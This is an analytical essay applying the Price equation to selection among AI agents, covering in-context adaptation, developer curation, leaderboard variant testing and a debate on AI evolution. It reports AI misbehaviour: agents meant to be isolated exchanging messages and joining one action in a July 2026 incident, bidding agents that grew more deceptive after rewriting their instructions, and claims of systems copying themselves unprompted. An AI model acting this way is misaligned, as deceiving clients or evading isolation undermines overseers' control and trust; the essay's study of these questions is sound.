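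There were three games. In the public goods game, contributions double and the group divides the total equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half contribute. In the common resource game, the resource regrows if players limit what they take. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0% at a game's lowest possible total payoff to 100% at its highest.

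| Game | Collective users: groups of 4, groups of 64 | Welfare: groups of 4, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40%, 11% | 65%, 4% |
| Collective risk | 18%, 9% | 57%, 23% |
| Common resource | 56%, 19% | 91%, 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably explains why Collective users remained common in two of the games with groups of four. Small groups are sometimes entirely Collective by chance, and if these groups do much better than others, they can make up for Collective users' losses in mixed groups. They did not calculate between-group and within-group terms, although their simulation contained the necessary data. Each agent plays in four groups per generation, so the calculation would divide it into quarters, as we divided B1 into halves.

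A one-round version of the public goods game shows what to expect. Let z be 1 for an agent that contributes and 0 for one that doesn't. An agent's payoff is 1 − z + 2Z, where Z is the share of contributors in its group. In random groups of n agents, the variance of Z is 1/n of the variance of z. If payoff is fitness, the Price terms before division by average fitness are:

| Group size | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
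|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.25 Var(z) | −0.75 Var(z) | −0.50 Var(z) |
| 64 | +0.02 Var(z) | −0.98 Var(z) | −0.97 Var(z) |

Smaller groups strengthen selection between groups, but not enough to make contributing advantageous. The 40% Collective share in the public goods game fits this better than the idea that group selection favoured Collective users overall. If payoffs had no effect on copying, chance and mutation would keep the two attitudes equally common on average, so 40% suggests weak selection against the Collective attitude. Only the common resource game, at 56%, ended above 50%. Unlike in the one-round version, strategies in the study could respond to earlier rounds, so a Collective agent could stop contributing when others stopped.

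Willis and colleagues also varied the number of games per generation. They had reasoned that playing few games preserves chance differences in group composition, which group selection can act on. Their results were not sensitive to the number of games but did depend on how strongly payoffs influenced copying. Larger groups carried a greater risk of poor outcomes throughout.

### Counts from a July 2026 incident

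Real records rarely come with assigned groups. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concerns a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents. It reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined one action. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports these counts.

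The design made each of the 1,200 agents its own group. All 1,200 may have formed a single group if membership is defined by message traffic. If it is defined by participation, 700 formed one group and about 500 were outside it. The total of 70,000 messages and files isn't enough to determine membership. It averages about 58 per agent, but a few agents may have sent most of them. If each message or file had gone to only one recipient, they could have connected at most about a tenth of the roughly 720,000 possible pairs. But a message on a shared board can reach any number of agents, including none, so an analyst would need to know who read what.

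The counts also don't include descendants. To group agents for the Price equation, an analyst would have to know whether anything determined how many successors each agent left, and whether that number depended on the other 1,199 agents, on the 700 or on nobody else. Grouping by participation creates another problem if participation is also the trait. Every agent in one group would score 1 and every agent in the other 0, so the within-group term would always be zero and all selection would appear as differences between groups.

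## In-context adaptation as a source of false selection

In-context adaptation is a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from its prompt, conversation or memory, with no change to its weights. Agents that work together can change one another's habits this way even if nobody retrains, copies or replaces them. For the Price equation, such a habit counts as heritable only if the agent's copies start with it. Otherwise it ends when the running copy stops. A log of the agent's own work looks the same in both cases, so when the agents that pick up a habit are also copied often, an analyst may conclude that selection is spreading it even if the copies don't inherit it.

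### What the copies start with

A habit can persist in an agent's copies even when the weights don't change, because operators also copy prompts and memory files. Suppose A4 learns to write notes and records the habit in its memory file. If the operator launches A4's three copies with the old prompt and an empty memory, none of them writes notes at first. If the operator also copies the memory file, all three do, and the number of note-writers among the twelve new agents rises from six to nine.

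According to *DriftGuard* (2026), persistent memory is now standard in commercial agents, so the second case may be common. A copied memory file also keeps changing after launch. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort what an agent has stored, and how an agent might save a convoluted workaround for a simple task and keep using it. A copy can therefore have a habit at launch and lose it a few weeks later.

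Notes written by teammates are different because they lie outside the agent. If A4 writes notes only because it reads its teammates' notes every day, the habit need not be in its prompt or memory. A copy of A4 may learn the habit again if it joins team A, but may never do so in another team. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes that such habits can reinforce themselves, since agents' outputs return as their inputs through shared memory or conversation history. In its example, one needlessly long reply sets a precedent for more. Guidance can also come from outside the team. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work by Tian (2026) in which a separate optimising program wrote strategic advice for two agents, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices.

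An agent that rewrites its own prompt edits the text that an operator would normally copy. New copies inherit the change if they start from the edited text, but not if the operator restores a template at every launch. This differs from the mutation bias that can arise when a program rewrites prompts during copying, because the agent's change happens during its working life and can affect how many copies it leaves.

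### Traits that respond to the environment

The biological counterpart of in-context adaptation is phenotypic plasticity, which Govaert (2018), in *Eco-evolutionary partitioning metrics*, defines as the ability of a single genotype to express different phenotypes (observable traits) in different environments. Some plastic traits are set during development, and others can change back and forth in an adult.

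Plasticity can account for much of the change in a wild population. Govaert reports that Réale and colleagues (2003) estimated that plasticity accounted for 62% of a change in when red squirrels gave birth. They needed detailed pedigrees for this estimate, which biologists rarely have. Many experiments on how fish affect their surroundings have used wild-caught fish, for which nobody can separate inherited differences from plastic ones.

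Biologists therefore distinguish selection from the response to selection. Selection acts on the traits that organisms express, whatever their genetic basis, so a plastic trait can help its bearer survive and breed. But the next generation responds to that selection only to the extent that offspring resemble their parents. *Does rapid evolution matter?*, a conference abstract, warns that ignoring non-heritable change can lead researchers to seriously overestimate or underestimate the ecological impact of evolution.

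### A4 learns to write notes

In the original example, A4 doesn't write notes and leaves three copies. Now suppose A4 reads its teammates' notes during the month and starts writing its own, while all the copy counts stay the same. The operator launches A4's copies from the old prompt with empty memories.

An analyst who scores the eight agents from end-of-month logs counts all four agents in team A as note-writers, so Z is 1 in team A and still 0.25 in team B. Each team is now 0.375 from the average instead of 0.25. Cov(W, Z) is 0.375 × 0.75 = 0.281, and dividing by 1.5 gives a between-team term of +0.188. Team A has no variation left, so its covariance is zero, while team B's is still −0.1875. Averaging the two and dividing by 1.5 gives a within-team term of −0.063. A4 now scores 1 and its three copies score 0, which gives a transmission term of −0.250.

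| When the analyst scores old and new agents | Between teams | Within teams | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the start of their month | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Old at the end of their month, new at the start | +0.188 | −0.063 | −0.250 | −0.125 |
| Both at the end, if A4's copies also learn | +0.188 | −0.063 | 0 | +0.125 |

The total in the middle row is not zero because it leaves out the learning itself. The full account runs from the start of one month to the start of the next:

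| Step | Share of note-writers afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the first month | 0.500 | |
| A4 learns to write notes | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| Selection weights each agent by its copies | 0.750 | +0.125 |
| A4's copies start from the old prompt | 0.500 | −0.250 |

Selection is +0.125 only because the agent that learned also left the most copies. If B2 had learned instead, the gain from learning would still be 0.125, but selection would be −0.042 and the loss on copying −0.083. The sign of the apparent selection therefore depends on which agent learns.

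The between-team term grows because learning makes team A uniform. Differences between the teams account for 25% of the variance in note-writing at the start of the month and 60% at the end. Contextual analysis has the same problem. Its team effect rises from +0.167 to +0.281 when end-of-month scores are used, while its individual effect barely changes, from −0.167 to −0.156.

The bottom row of the first table is the most misleading. A4's copies join team A, read the same notes and pick up the habit of writing notes again, so nine of the twelve agents write notes by the end of the second month. Parents and copies match perfectly, and the analyst records selection for a faithfully inherited trait. If the operator moved A4's copies to a team without notes, the habit would disappear.

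### The three-way partition

Biologists have faced the same problem with microbes, which can respond to a new environment within hours and evolve within weeks. Collins and Gardner (2009), in *Integrating physiological, ecological and evolutionary change*, used the Price equation to split a community's response into physiological, evolutionary and ecological parts that add up. Let z be an individual's trait before it responds to new conditions and z* its trait afterwards, with Z* as the group average of z*. For groups of equal size, the partition is:

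w̄Δz̄ = w̄E(z* − z) + average within-group Cov(w, z*) + Cov(W, Z*)

The term for change within individuals is an average over the ancestors, not weighted by fitness. The other two are the usual selection terms, calculated from individuals' traits after they respond. Suppose each team of agents descends from its own template, so that a team is one lineage.

| Part | In microbes | In agents | Eight agents |
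|---|---|---|---|
| Change within individuals | Cells respond without genetic change | Running agents adapt to their context | +0.125 |
| Change within lineages | One genetic variant outgrows another in the same strain | One prompt version outnumbers another from the same template | −0.063 |
| Change between lineages | One strain displaces another | One template's descendants displace another's | +0.188 |

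These terms add up to +0.250, the rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If A4's copies inherit its memory file, this is the whole change. If they start from the old prompt, we have to add a further term of −0.250 for the loss on copying. That term isn't needed for microbes that stay in the new conditions and keep responding to them.

Govaert notes that Collins and Gardner include mutation as well as plastic responses in the part for change within individuals. In a comparison of methods that Govaert describes, the Price equation could not separate plasticity from genetic change within a lineage. Similarly, if somebody edits A4's prompt halfway through the month without recording it, the partition will count the edit as adaptation.

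Collins (2010), in *Competition limits adaptation and productivity in a photosynthetic alga at elevated CO2*, applied the partition to three strains of a single-celled alga. One strain was normal, one fixed carbon slowly, and one had a defect in the system that concentrates carbon inside the cell. She grew them alone or together for about 320 generations, in either ordinary air or air with 1% carbon dioxide. The trait was absorbance, the amount of light a culture blocks, which indicates how much algae it contains. The table gives the results at constant high carbon dioxide.

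| Community | Within individuals | Within strains | Between strains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal strain alone | +0.180 | +0.559 | – | +0.739 |
| Slow fixer alone | +0.097 | +0.718 | – | +0.814 |
| Concentration mutant alone | +0.613 | −0.597 | – | +0.015 |
| Both mutants together | +0.355 | +0.060 | −0.260 | +0.155 |
| All three together | +0.296 | +0.226 | −0.307 | +0.216 |

When the concentration mutant grew alone, its biomass hardly changed over the experiment because a large immediate response and a large evolutionary loss cancelled out. Collins could separate the two effects because she had measured the ancestral strains in both environments. An operator who wants the same partition needs scores for the old agents in both the old and the new context. *Experimentally decomposing phytoplankton community change* (2021) lists these heavy data requirements as a drawback of most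 partitions of this kind.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Experiments on AI agents suggest that adaptation can be large compared with selection. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines, and a client agent chose a winner based only on the bidders' public statements. An audit agent that could see the profiles counted false claims. After a session, a bidder reflected on the record, including its rival's moves, and rewrote its own instructions, but its weights didn't change.

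The table averages the results for six models whose instructions didn't mention deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns with deceptive content | 48% | 63% |

Most agents already made false claims in nearly every session, so the change shows mainly in the share of deceptive turns, which rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in every model. Each agent has exactly one successor, itself with new instructions, so every agent's fitness is 1, the selection term is zero, and the whole 15-point rise is transmission.

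Suppose an operator then copied the six agents in proportion to the bids they had won, keeping their rewritten instructions. Selection would raise the average share of deceptive turns by about 1 point. An analyst who saw only that deception and wins had risen together could easily attribute the other 15 points to selection too.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had only one round of rewriting and no population in which strategies spread. Pilgrim and colleagues similarly contrast this individual process with selection among prompts in their own simulated markets.

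The comparison has other weaknesses. The figures before rewriting are identical to the study's results for single-turn bidding, so a difference in format between the two phases could account for some of the change. GPT-4o played both client and auditor, although Ying and colleagues report that its judgements closely matched those of human annotators. The result also depends on the measure of deception. When the researchers steered the rewriting towards honesty, only about 40% of turns were deceptive, but two models made more than five false claims per session, against about 3.7 after unsteered rewriting. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as rhetorical effort, even though they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

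A rewritten prompt can also keep its advantage in new settings. Ying and colleagues took strategies developed in one scenario and tested them in nine others. Agents whose prompts had not been rewritten won 11% to 22% of the bids there, while Gemini and Qwen agents that had been told to develop misleading strategies won all of them. Copies that inherited such a prompt would probably keep winning, at least against similar rivals, so an operator who copied the edited text would turn an adaptation into a heritable trait.

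### Memories that change an agent's choices

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, measured how much memory alone can change an agent's behaviour. They gave an agent a professional task and a tool with several settings, such as how thoroughly to validate a product catalogue before a merge. The agent had either no stored memories, neutral memories about the user's private life, or memories that revealed a personal leaning, such as a habit of skimming novels. None of the memories was relevant to the task. They scored the share of critical settings that changed to a worse value than the agent chose without memory.

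Across eight models, the score was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. A few sentences in a memory file can therefore make two copies with the same weights and prompt behave very differently. An analyst who measured caution from the logs of such agents would be measuring their users' influence as well as the agents' own tendencies.

These figures describe a worst case. The researchers planted the memories instead of having the agents learn them, and a program revised each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The memories could also repeat words from the names of a tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues gave agents biased memories from other scenarios, which shared no such words, the effect was 85% as large in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% as large in GPT-5.4.

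Some traits are also more sensitive to memory than others. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as having settings that personal preferences could shift. In a test of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, they induced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. An analyst can use a similar test to choose traits that depend less on context.

### A fixed probe with an empty context

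One remedy is to score a fresh copy of every agent on the same task with an empty context. Biologists do something similar in common-garden experiments, where they raise different genotypes under the same conditions. A4 would score 0 on this test before and after it learned, and the terms would return to +0.125, −0.125 and 0.

The main objection is that a trait scored without context may not be the one that raised the agent's fitness. Suppose the operator launched three copies of A4 because its new notes were useful. The probe, run without that context, records A4 as an agent that doesn't write notes. Because A4 also has the most copies in its team, the within-team term indicates selection against note-writing, even though the operator was rewarding it.

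Collins's algae show that a strain's growth when measured alone can be a poor guide to how well it competes. The concentration mutant initially grew fastest in both ordinary air and high carbon dioxide, but it won only three of the six kinds of competition. The strength of a strain's initial growth response to extra carbon dioxide did not predict the winner either, though Collins acknowledges that with only three strains, her tests had little power to detect such a relationship. Adapting less when evolving alone did predict winning.

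An analyst can reduce the problem by probing the populations in more than one context. Suppose only A4 and its copies respond to notes, and the analyst probes both populations once with an empty context and once with teammates' notes.

| Share that write notes | Empty context | Context with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original agents | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Twelve copies | 0.500 | 0.750 |

With an empty context, the share is the same in both populations. With notes, it is 0.125 higher in the copies than in the original agents, because agents that learn from notes have become more common. Govaert describes a method that separates these effects by comparing reaction norms, the patterns of response to different environments. In this example, the original agents' response to notes contributes +0.125, the change in behaviour without notes contributes 0, and the change in responsiveness contributes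 +0.125. These sum to the difference of 0.250 between the original agents without notes and the copies with them.

Stoks and colleagues (2016) used this method on water fleas from three periods with different numbers of fish, testing each group with and without the scent of fish. As fish became common, the fleas changed mainly in how they responded to the scent. When fish became rarer again, the main change was in their average traits. An operator that keeps old prompts and can still run the old weights could test past agents the same way.

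The analyst still has to decide which context to hold fixed. *Host–parasite coevolution* separates selection from environmental change by measuring the new generation of parasites against the old hosts and then against the new ones. For the agents, total selection is zero if the context is fixed at "no notes" and +0.125 if it is fixed at "notes". The better choice is the context in which the agents earned their copies.

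### Resetting memory and logging the context

An operator could instead clear every agent's memory before scoring. This removes habits stored in memory files, but not those that depend on notes in a shared workspace or on a prompt that the agent has rewritten. It also removes too much if the operator copies memory files to new agents, because descendants then inherit the files. Clearing the memory of working agents would also lose useful information, so it makes more sense to clear and score duplicates.

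An empty memory may also be a poor baseline. In the experiments by Dabas and colleagues, neutral memories shifted 5% to 12% of critical settings even though they expressed no leaning. An analyst who compares an agent's own memory with an empty one therefore measures both the effect of having any memory and the effect of what the agent learned. Adding a third run with neutral memories of similar length separates the two effects.

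Logging the context with each score does not disturb the agents. The record would include the current prompt, the memories the agent retrieved, the notes it read and the date. The date shows whether the operator decided on A4's copies before A4 started writing notes. If so, the note-writing can't have influenced the decision, and the start-of-month score is the right one for measuring selection.

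Logs may not be enough to separate an agent's effect from its context's, because the two may never vary independently. A4 has only ever worked with three note-writing teammates, while B2, B3 and B4 each had one. No regression on these records can determine whether A4 would have learned in team B or B2 in team A. To find the effect of one memory, an analyst has to neutralise it and run the task again. *DriftGuard* points out that this can require an extra run for every retrieved memory at each action, which is too slow for a live service. An analyst working on old logs has more time, but needs the same model version and tools.

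### Moving agents between teams

In a transplant experiment, biologists move individuals from each location to all the others. Similarly, an operator could run a duplicate of each agent in both teams and score it there. If A1 writes notes in both, it keeps the habit when it changes teams. If A4 writes notes in team A but its duplicate in team B doesn't, the habit comes from the team. If B2's duplicate begins to write notes in team A, then B2 and A4 may differ only in where the operator first put them.

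The test result is clear only if the duplicate starts without A4's memory file, since the file could carry the habit into team B. Without the file, the duplicate may take as long to adapt as A4 did. A duplicate of a note-writer also changes the team it joins. When A1's duplicate joins team B as a fifth member, the share of note-writers there rises from 25% to 40%, and the other agents have more notes to learn from. The operator can limit this effect by moving one agent at a time for a short period, but a visit of a few hours would be too short to reveal a habit that takes a week of reading notes to form.

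## Developer curation as a source of false selection

Developer curation is the process by which people who build or run agents choose which versions to test, release, copy, promote and retire. It mostly affects the copy counts in a log, whereas in-context adaptation distorts the trait scores. The eight agents in the shared example don't copy themselves. An operator gives A4 three copies and B1 none, so every fitness value in the example reflects an operator's decision. The operator may have been responding to the habit of writing notes, to something that happened to accompany it, or to neither.

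### One decision behind both the trait and the copies

The rule w = −z + 4Z fits all eight agents exactly, and it seems to show that a team earns copies by having many note-writers. But suppose that team A serves a large customer and team B a small one. The large customer wants written handovers, so the operator told three of team A's agents to write notes. The large customer also has more work, so the operator gave team A's agents extra copies. Let c be 1 for agents that serve the large customer and 0 for the rest:

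w = 1 − z + 2c

This gives two copies each to A1, A2 and A3, three to A4, none to B1 and one to each of B1's teammates. These are the original copy counts, so the new rule fits exactly as well as the old one.

No regression on these eight agents can show which of the two rules is correct, because the team with more note-writers is also the team with the large customer. If the customer rule is correct, the between-team term of +0.125 is the sum of +0.167 from the customer's extra copies and −0.042 from the lower copy counts of individual note-writers.

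To tell the rules apart, the analyst needs teams in which larger customers don't go with more note-writers, such as team C, with three note-writers and a small customer, and team D, with one note-writer and a large customer.

| Team | Note-writers | Customer | Copies if w = −z + 4Z | Copies if w = 1 − z + 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | Large | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1 of 4 | Small | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 of 4 | Small | 9 | 1 |
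| D | 1 of 4 | Large | 3 | 11 |

Suppose the copies in all four teams follow the customer rule. In a regression of w on z and Z, the coefficient on an agent's own habit is still −1, but the coefficient on the team's composition falls from 4 to 0. The between-team Price term becomes −0.042 and the within-team term becomes −0.125, for a total of −0.167. A direct count gives the same total, since 8 of the 24 copies write notes, compared with 8 of the 16 original agents.

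In teams A and B, note-writers and other agents both averaged 1.5 copies, but only because three of the four note-writers worked for the large customer, which had more work. Across all four teams, note-writers averaged one copy and the others averaged two. The large customer's extra work had therefore concealed selection against note-writers in the original log, which showed no overall change.

Biologists have the same problem with wild populations. A plant on rich soil may grow taller and set more seed even if height has no effect on seed production. In 1992 Mark Rausher showed how environmental causes shared by trait and fitness bias the usual regressions of fitness on traits. He proposed comparing families instead of individuals, with each family's members spread across the environment so that differences in soil average out. An operator could similarly run each prompt for several customers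 and compare the averages.

Four teams are still very few. The regression has to estimate a constant, an effect of composition and an effect of the customer from four team averages, which leaves one degree of freedom to check the fit. If the effect of note-writing differed between large and small customers, the analyst would need a fourth coefficient, and the regression would then fit any four averages perfectly.

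Adding the customer to the regression can also be a mistake. Suppose the operator assigned the large customer to team A because its agents already wrote notes. Notes then brought team A its copies through the customer, and controlling for the customer would remove a real effect. The log would contain the same numbers if the operator had assigned the customer for another reason. An analyst might be able to distinguish the two cases by checking whether the note-writing instruction entered team A's prompts before or after the customer arrived.

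### Variants that nobody logs

A shared cause can mislead even an analyst who has records of every agent. A different problem arises if the developer discards some variants before the log begins. Biologists face the same problem when individuals die before they express the trait being measured. Alan Grafen named these individuals the "invisible fraction" in 1988.

*Detecting the "invisible fraction" bias in resurrection experiments* describes a three-year field experiment by Mojica and Kelly on the wildflower *Mimulus guttatus*. Earlier studies of mature plants had consistently found that those with wider flowers produced more seed. Mojica and Kelly planted seedlings from lines bred for large or small flowers. Among plants that reached adulthood, the large-flowered line produced twice as much seed as the small-flowered line, as expected, but ten times as many of its seedlings had died young.

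The effect on lifetime success depends on how common early death was. If a fraction m of the small-flowered seedlings die, the large-flowered line's lifetime success is 2(1 − 10m)/(1 − m) times that of the small-flowered line. Its advantage disappears when m is about 5%. At 8%, it leaves less than half as many seeds as the small-flowered line, although a biologist who measured only flowering plants would find the large-flowered line more successful.

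The operator may also have written agents, besides these eight, that never appeared in the logs. Suppose the operator first wrote twelve agents, six for each team. Four of them, two in each team, wrote notes and failed a speed test before launch, so the operator deleted them.

| Ancestors counted | Between teams | Within teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight agents in the log | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
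| All twelve agents | +0.083 | −0.250 | −0.167 |

The equation balances in both rows. With all twelve agents counted, the share of note-writers falls from two thirds to a half, and most of the selection against them happened before the log began. If only two of the four deleted agents had been note-writers, the total would still be zero.

According to *The missing fraction problem as an episodes of selection problem*, the bias arises only if early deaths depend on some trait and that trait is correlated with the one measured later. Here, the speed test causes the early deaths, and the correlation arises because writing notes takes time. Hadfield (2008), in *Estimating evolutionary parameters when viability selection is operating*, treats the invisible fraction as a statistical missing-data problem and finds that an analyst can safely ignore it only under restrictive conditions. A developer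 can keep the file of a rejected variant and score it later, whereas a botanist cannot measure the flowers of a plant that died before blooming.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Outsiders rarely see how many variants a company discards. The best public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where visitors type a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, which companies advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

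"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on Arena and then published the rating of only one. Between January and March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private variants. Google tested ten, the startup Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images was included. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their experiments included four private variants of Cohere's own from the same period.

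A company that picks the best of several ratings can gain both from finding a better variant and from luck with voters. To isolate luck, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

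Arena replied that the difference between the two identical copies' scores is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes the higher of two scores. If the reported margins of about 22 points are 95% intervals, the higher of two identical copies' scores will be about 6 points too high on average.

The size of the advantage from testing many variants is less certain. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing twenty raised it by about 50. The two figures can't both describe the same simulation, because the best of twenty draws is on average higher than the best of ten. Arena objects that the result depends on the spread between variants, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates the bias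 at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the bias shrinks to zero as new visitors vote.

The two sides also disagree about access. Arena says that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has room for, that it published its policy in March 2024, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues infer from the pattern of submissions that only certain providers knew they could submit multiple variants.

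The dispute over points concerns the score of the released model, but the withdrawn variants matter just as much for a Price equation. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that Arena's first response didn't address the unpublished scores, which he thinks would help people judge how well a company builds useful models.

The two versions in the larger pair of models averaged 1,078, so releasing only the one that scored 1,097 is selection of +19 points. If fresh votes later put the released version at 1,085, the 12-point fall would count as transmission, and the total change would be +7. An analyst with only the public leaderboard would have a single ancestor, find no selection, and record a model that got 12 points worse.

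A withdrawn variant with no public share may also contribute to the next generation, because its developer can train the next model on the prompts it received. Companies that serve their own models to Arena see the requests that visitors send, and Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

The public sometimes learns that a release was cancelled, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, but by then the developer has usually announced the model. Most candidates that a company tests have no public name.

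### Defaults, prices and retirements

A developer can also change a model's share of use after release without changing what the model does. Arena's staff, for example, decide how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues measured the share of a day's contests that each model took part in. The highest share for any model from Google or OpenAI was 34%, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best.

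If an analyst used these contests as a fitness proxy, models from large companies would look fitter partly because Arena showed them more often. If Arena's staff favour models with high ratings, the proxy would measure the staff's response to ratings, not visitors' demand for the models.

Retirement has an even larger effect. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had reduced the appearances of 205 of the 243 models to almost nothing, often without telling the developer. Of these, 64% had published weights or were fully open-source. Arena has since promised to mark retired models explicitly. Under one published rule, Arena can retire a model after 3,000 votes if two newer models exist in the same series, so a company that releases often can cause its own older models to be retired, whatever their traits.

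Disputes over share can also arise because the two sides define categories differently. Arena objected that the study put open models at only 8.8% of the leaderboard when its own statistics gave 40.9%. The published version of the study gives 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with published weights but more restrictive terms. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

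Commercial services make comparable decisions about the models their customers use. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but not from the API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. After a retirement like this, users can still choose the model in one part of the market but not in another.

In an invented example, a company has two models, X and Y. X handles 60% of sessions in the company's chat app and 20% in its API. The app and the API are equally busy, so X handles 40% of all sessions. The company then retires X from the app only, and X's overall share falls to 10%. The Price equation gives a selection term of −0.30 for any trait that X has and Y lacks, such as a particular way of handling criticism or a habit of apologising often. Within the API, X's share stays at 20%, so selection there is zero.

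The API is a useful but imperfect comparison. Some chat users may follow the model to the API and raise its share there, while businesses may leave it because they expect the developer to withdraw it there too. Businesses also want different things from a model than chat users do, so a trait could be under selection in one place and not the other.

A new default model can take most of a service's use within days because many people never change the model selected for them. Prices are harder to classify because they can depend on the trait. When services charge by the token, a wordy model costs more per task than a terser rival with the same price per token. Its wordiness has reduced its fitness if customers leave for that reason, but not if they leave because a rival company is giving its own model away for a month.

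### Whether curation counts as selection

People decide nearly everything about which agents exist, so removing the effects of every developer decision would leave almost nothing in most logs. An analyst therefore has to decide whether curation contaminates the measurement of selection or is itself the selection. A 2026 debate in PNAS and elsewhere concerned the closely related question of whether developers' choices make the evolution of AI safe or dangerous.

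*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, treats curation as one form of selection. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In their view, breeding can be dangerous too. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers chose animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control over their reproduction, whereas AI developers choose for cognitive ability, which may weaken that control. On this account, an analyst who subtracted the effects of curation would be discarding the process that might weaken human control.

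In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich make the strongest case for keeping curation separate from natural selection, although they don't deny that breeding satisfies the minimal definition. They are responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: variation, differences in fitness and heredity. Boudry and Friederich point out that these conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and argue that this matters a great deal for predicting traits.

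Boudry and Friederich's main comparison is with dogs. Breeders have favoured many dogs for obedience and low aggression and have killed dogs that attacked people, so selection produced the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders have bred dogs to fight. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it "goes feral" if it regains that control. Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated population can be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality. The traits of a domesticated population depend on what its breeders want, so a rise in obedience among released models is poor evidence of what would spread among agents that copied themselves.

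Müller and colleagues object that this picture assumes central control. They argue that when anyone can copy and modify a published model, many users, hobbyists and competitors shape its success, and a company that selects for docility can't stop a later platform from selecting for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that breeding by many people is still breeding, as with medieval crops, which came from countless separate and often unconscious choices by farmers. He also thinks that varied selectors make AI systems less likely to all converge on one type.

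Boudry applies the same test to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive of self-modifying coding agents that Müller and colleagues regard as a step towards an ecosystem. He considers it a breeding programme because people chose its coding benchmarks.

Boudry condensed these points into a comment in PNAS, concluding that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. They also cite reports that current AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that selecting on behaviour is risky but notes that breeders did so for millennia without understanding genetics.

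A dog breeder sees a bite when it happens, but a developer who tests a variant a thousand times will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand runs, so neither the release decision nor the trait score z will reflect it. Two variants that differ only in that failure will have the same z, and the analyst will find no selection for or against it, even if one variant replaces the other everywhere.

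### What changes if curation is the cause

All sides of this debate could use the Price equation and get the same terms. The operator might have copied team A's agents because it liked their notes or because a large customer needed them, or the agents might have launched their own copies on spare servers. The copy counts would be the same in each case, so the selection terms would be too.

The three causal claims imply different things about the future. After one month, team A has nine agents, six of which write notes, and team B has three agents, none of which write notes.

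| What determines the next copies | Note-writers a month later |
|---|---|
| The team's composition (w = −z + 4Z) | 55.6% |
| The customer, who stays with team A (w = 1 − z + 2c) | 50% |
| The customer, who leaves (w = 1 − z) | 0% |

The operator could therefore eliminate note-writing in a month by losing one contract, even if no one decided to stop it. If agents were launching their own copies, losing the contract or a change in the operator's preferences would not necessarily affect note-writing.

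Whether developer curation distorts a measure of selection depends on the analyst's claim. If the claim is only that note-writers left more or fewer copies, every cause of copying counts. If the claim is that note-writing affects success, the analyst has to ask whether the developer would have made the same decision about an agent that did not write notes. A developer selects for note-writing if it copies agents because their notes are useful, but not if it copies them because of a large contract, even if the covariance between note-writing and number of copies is the same in both cases.

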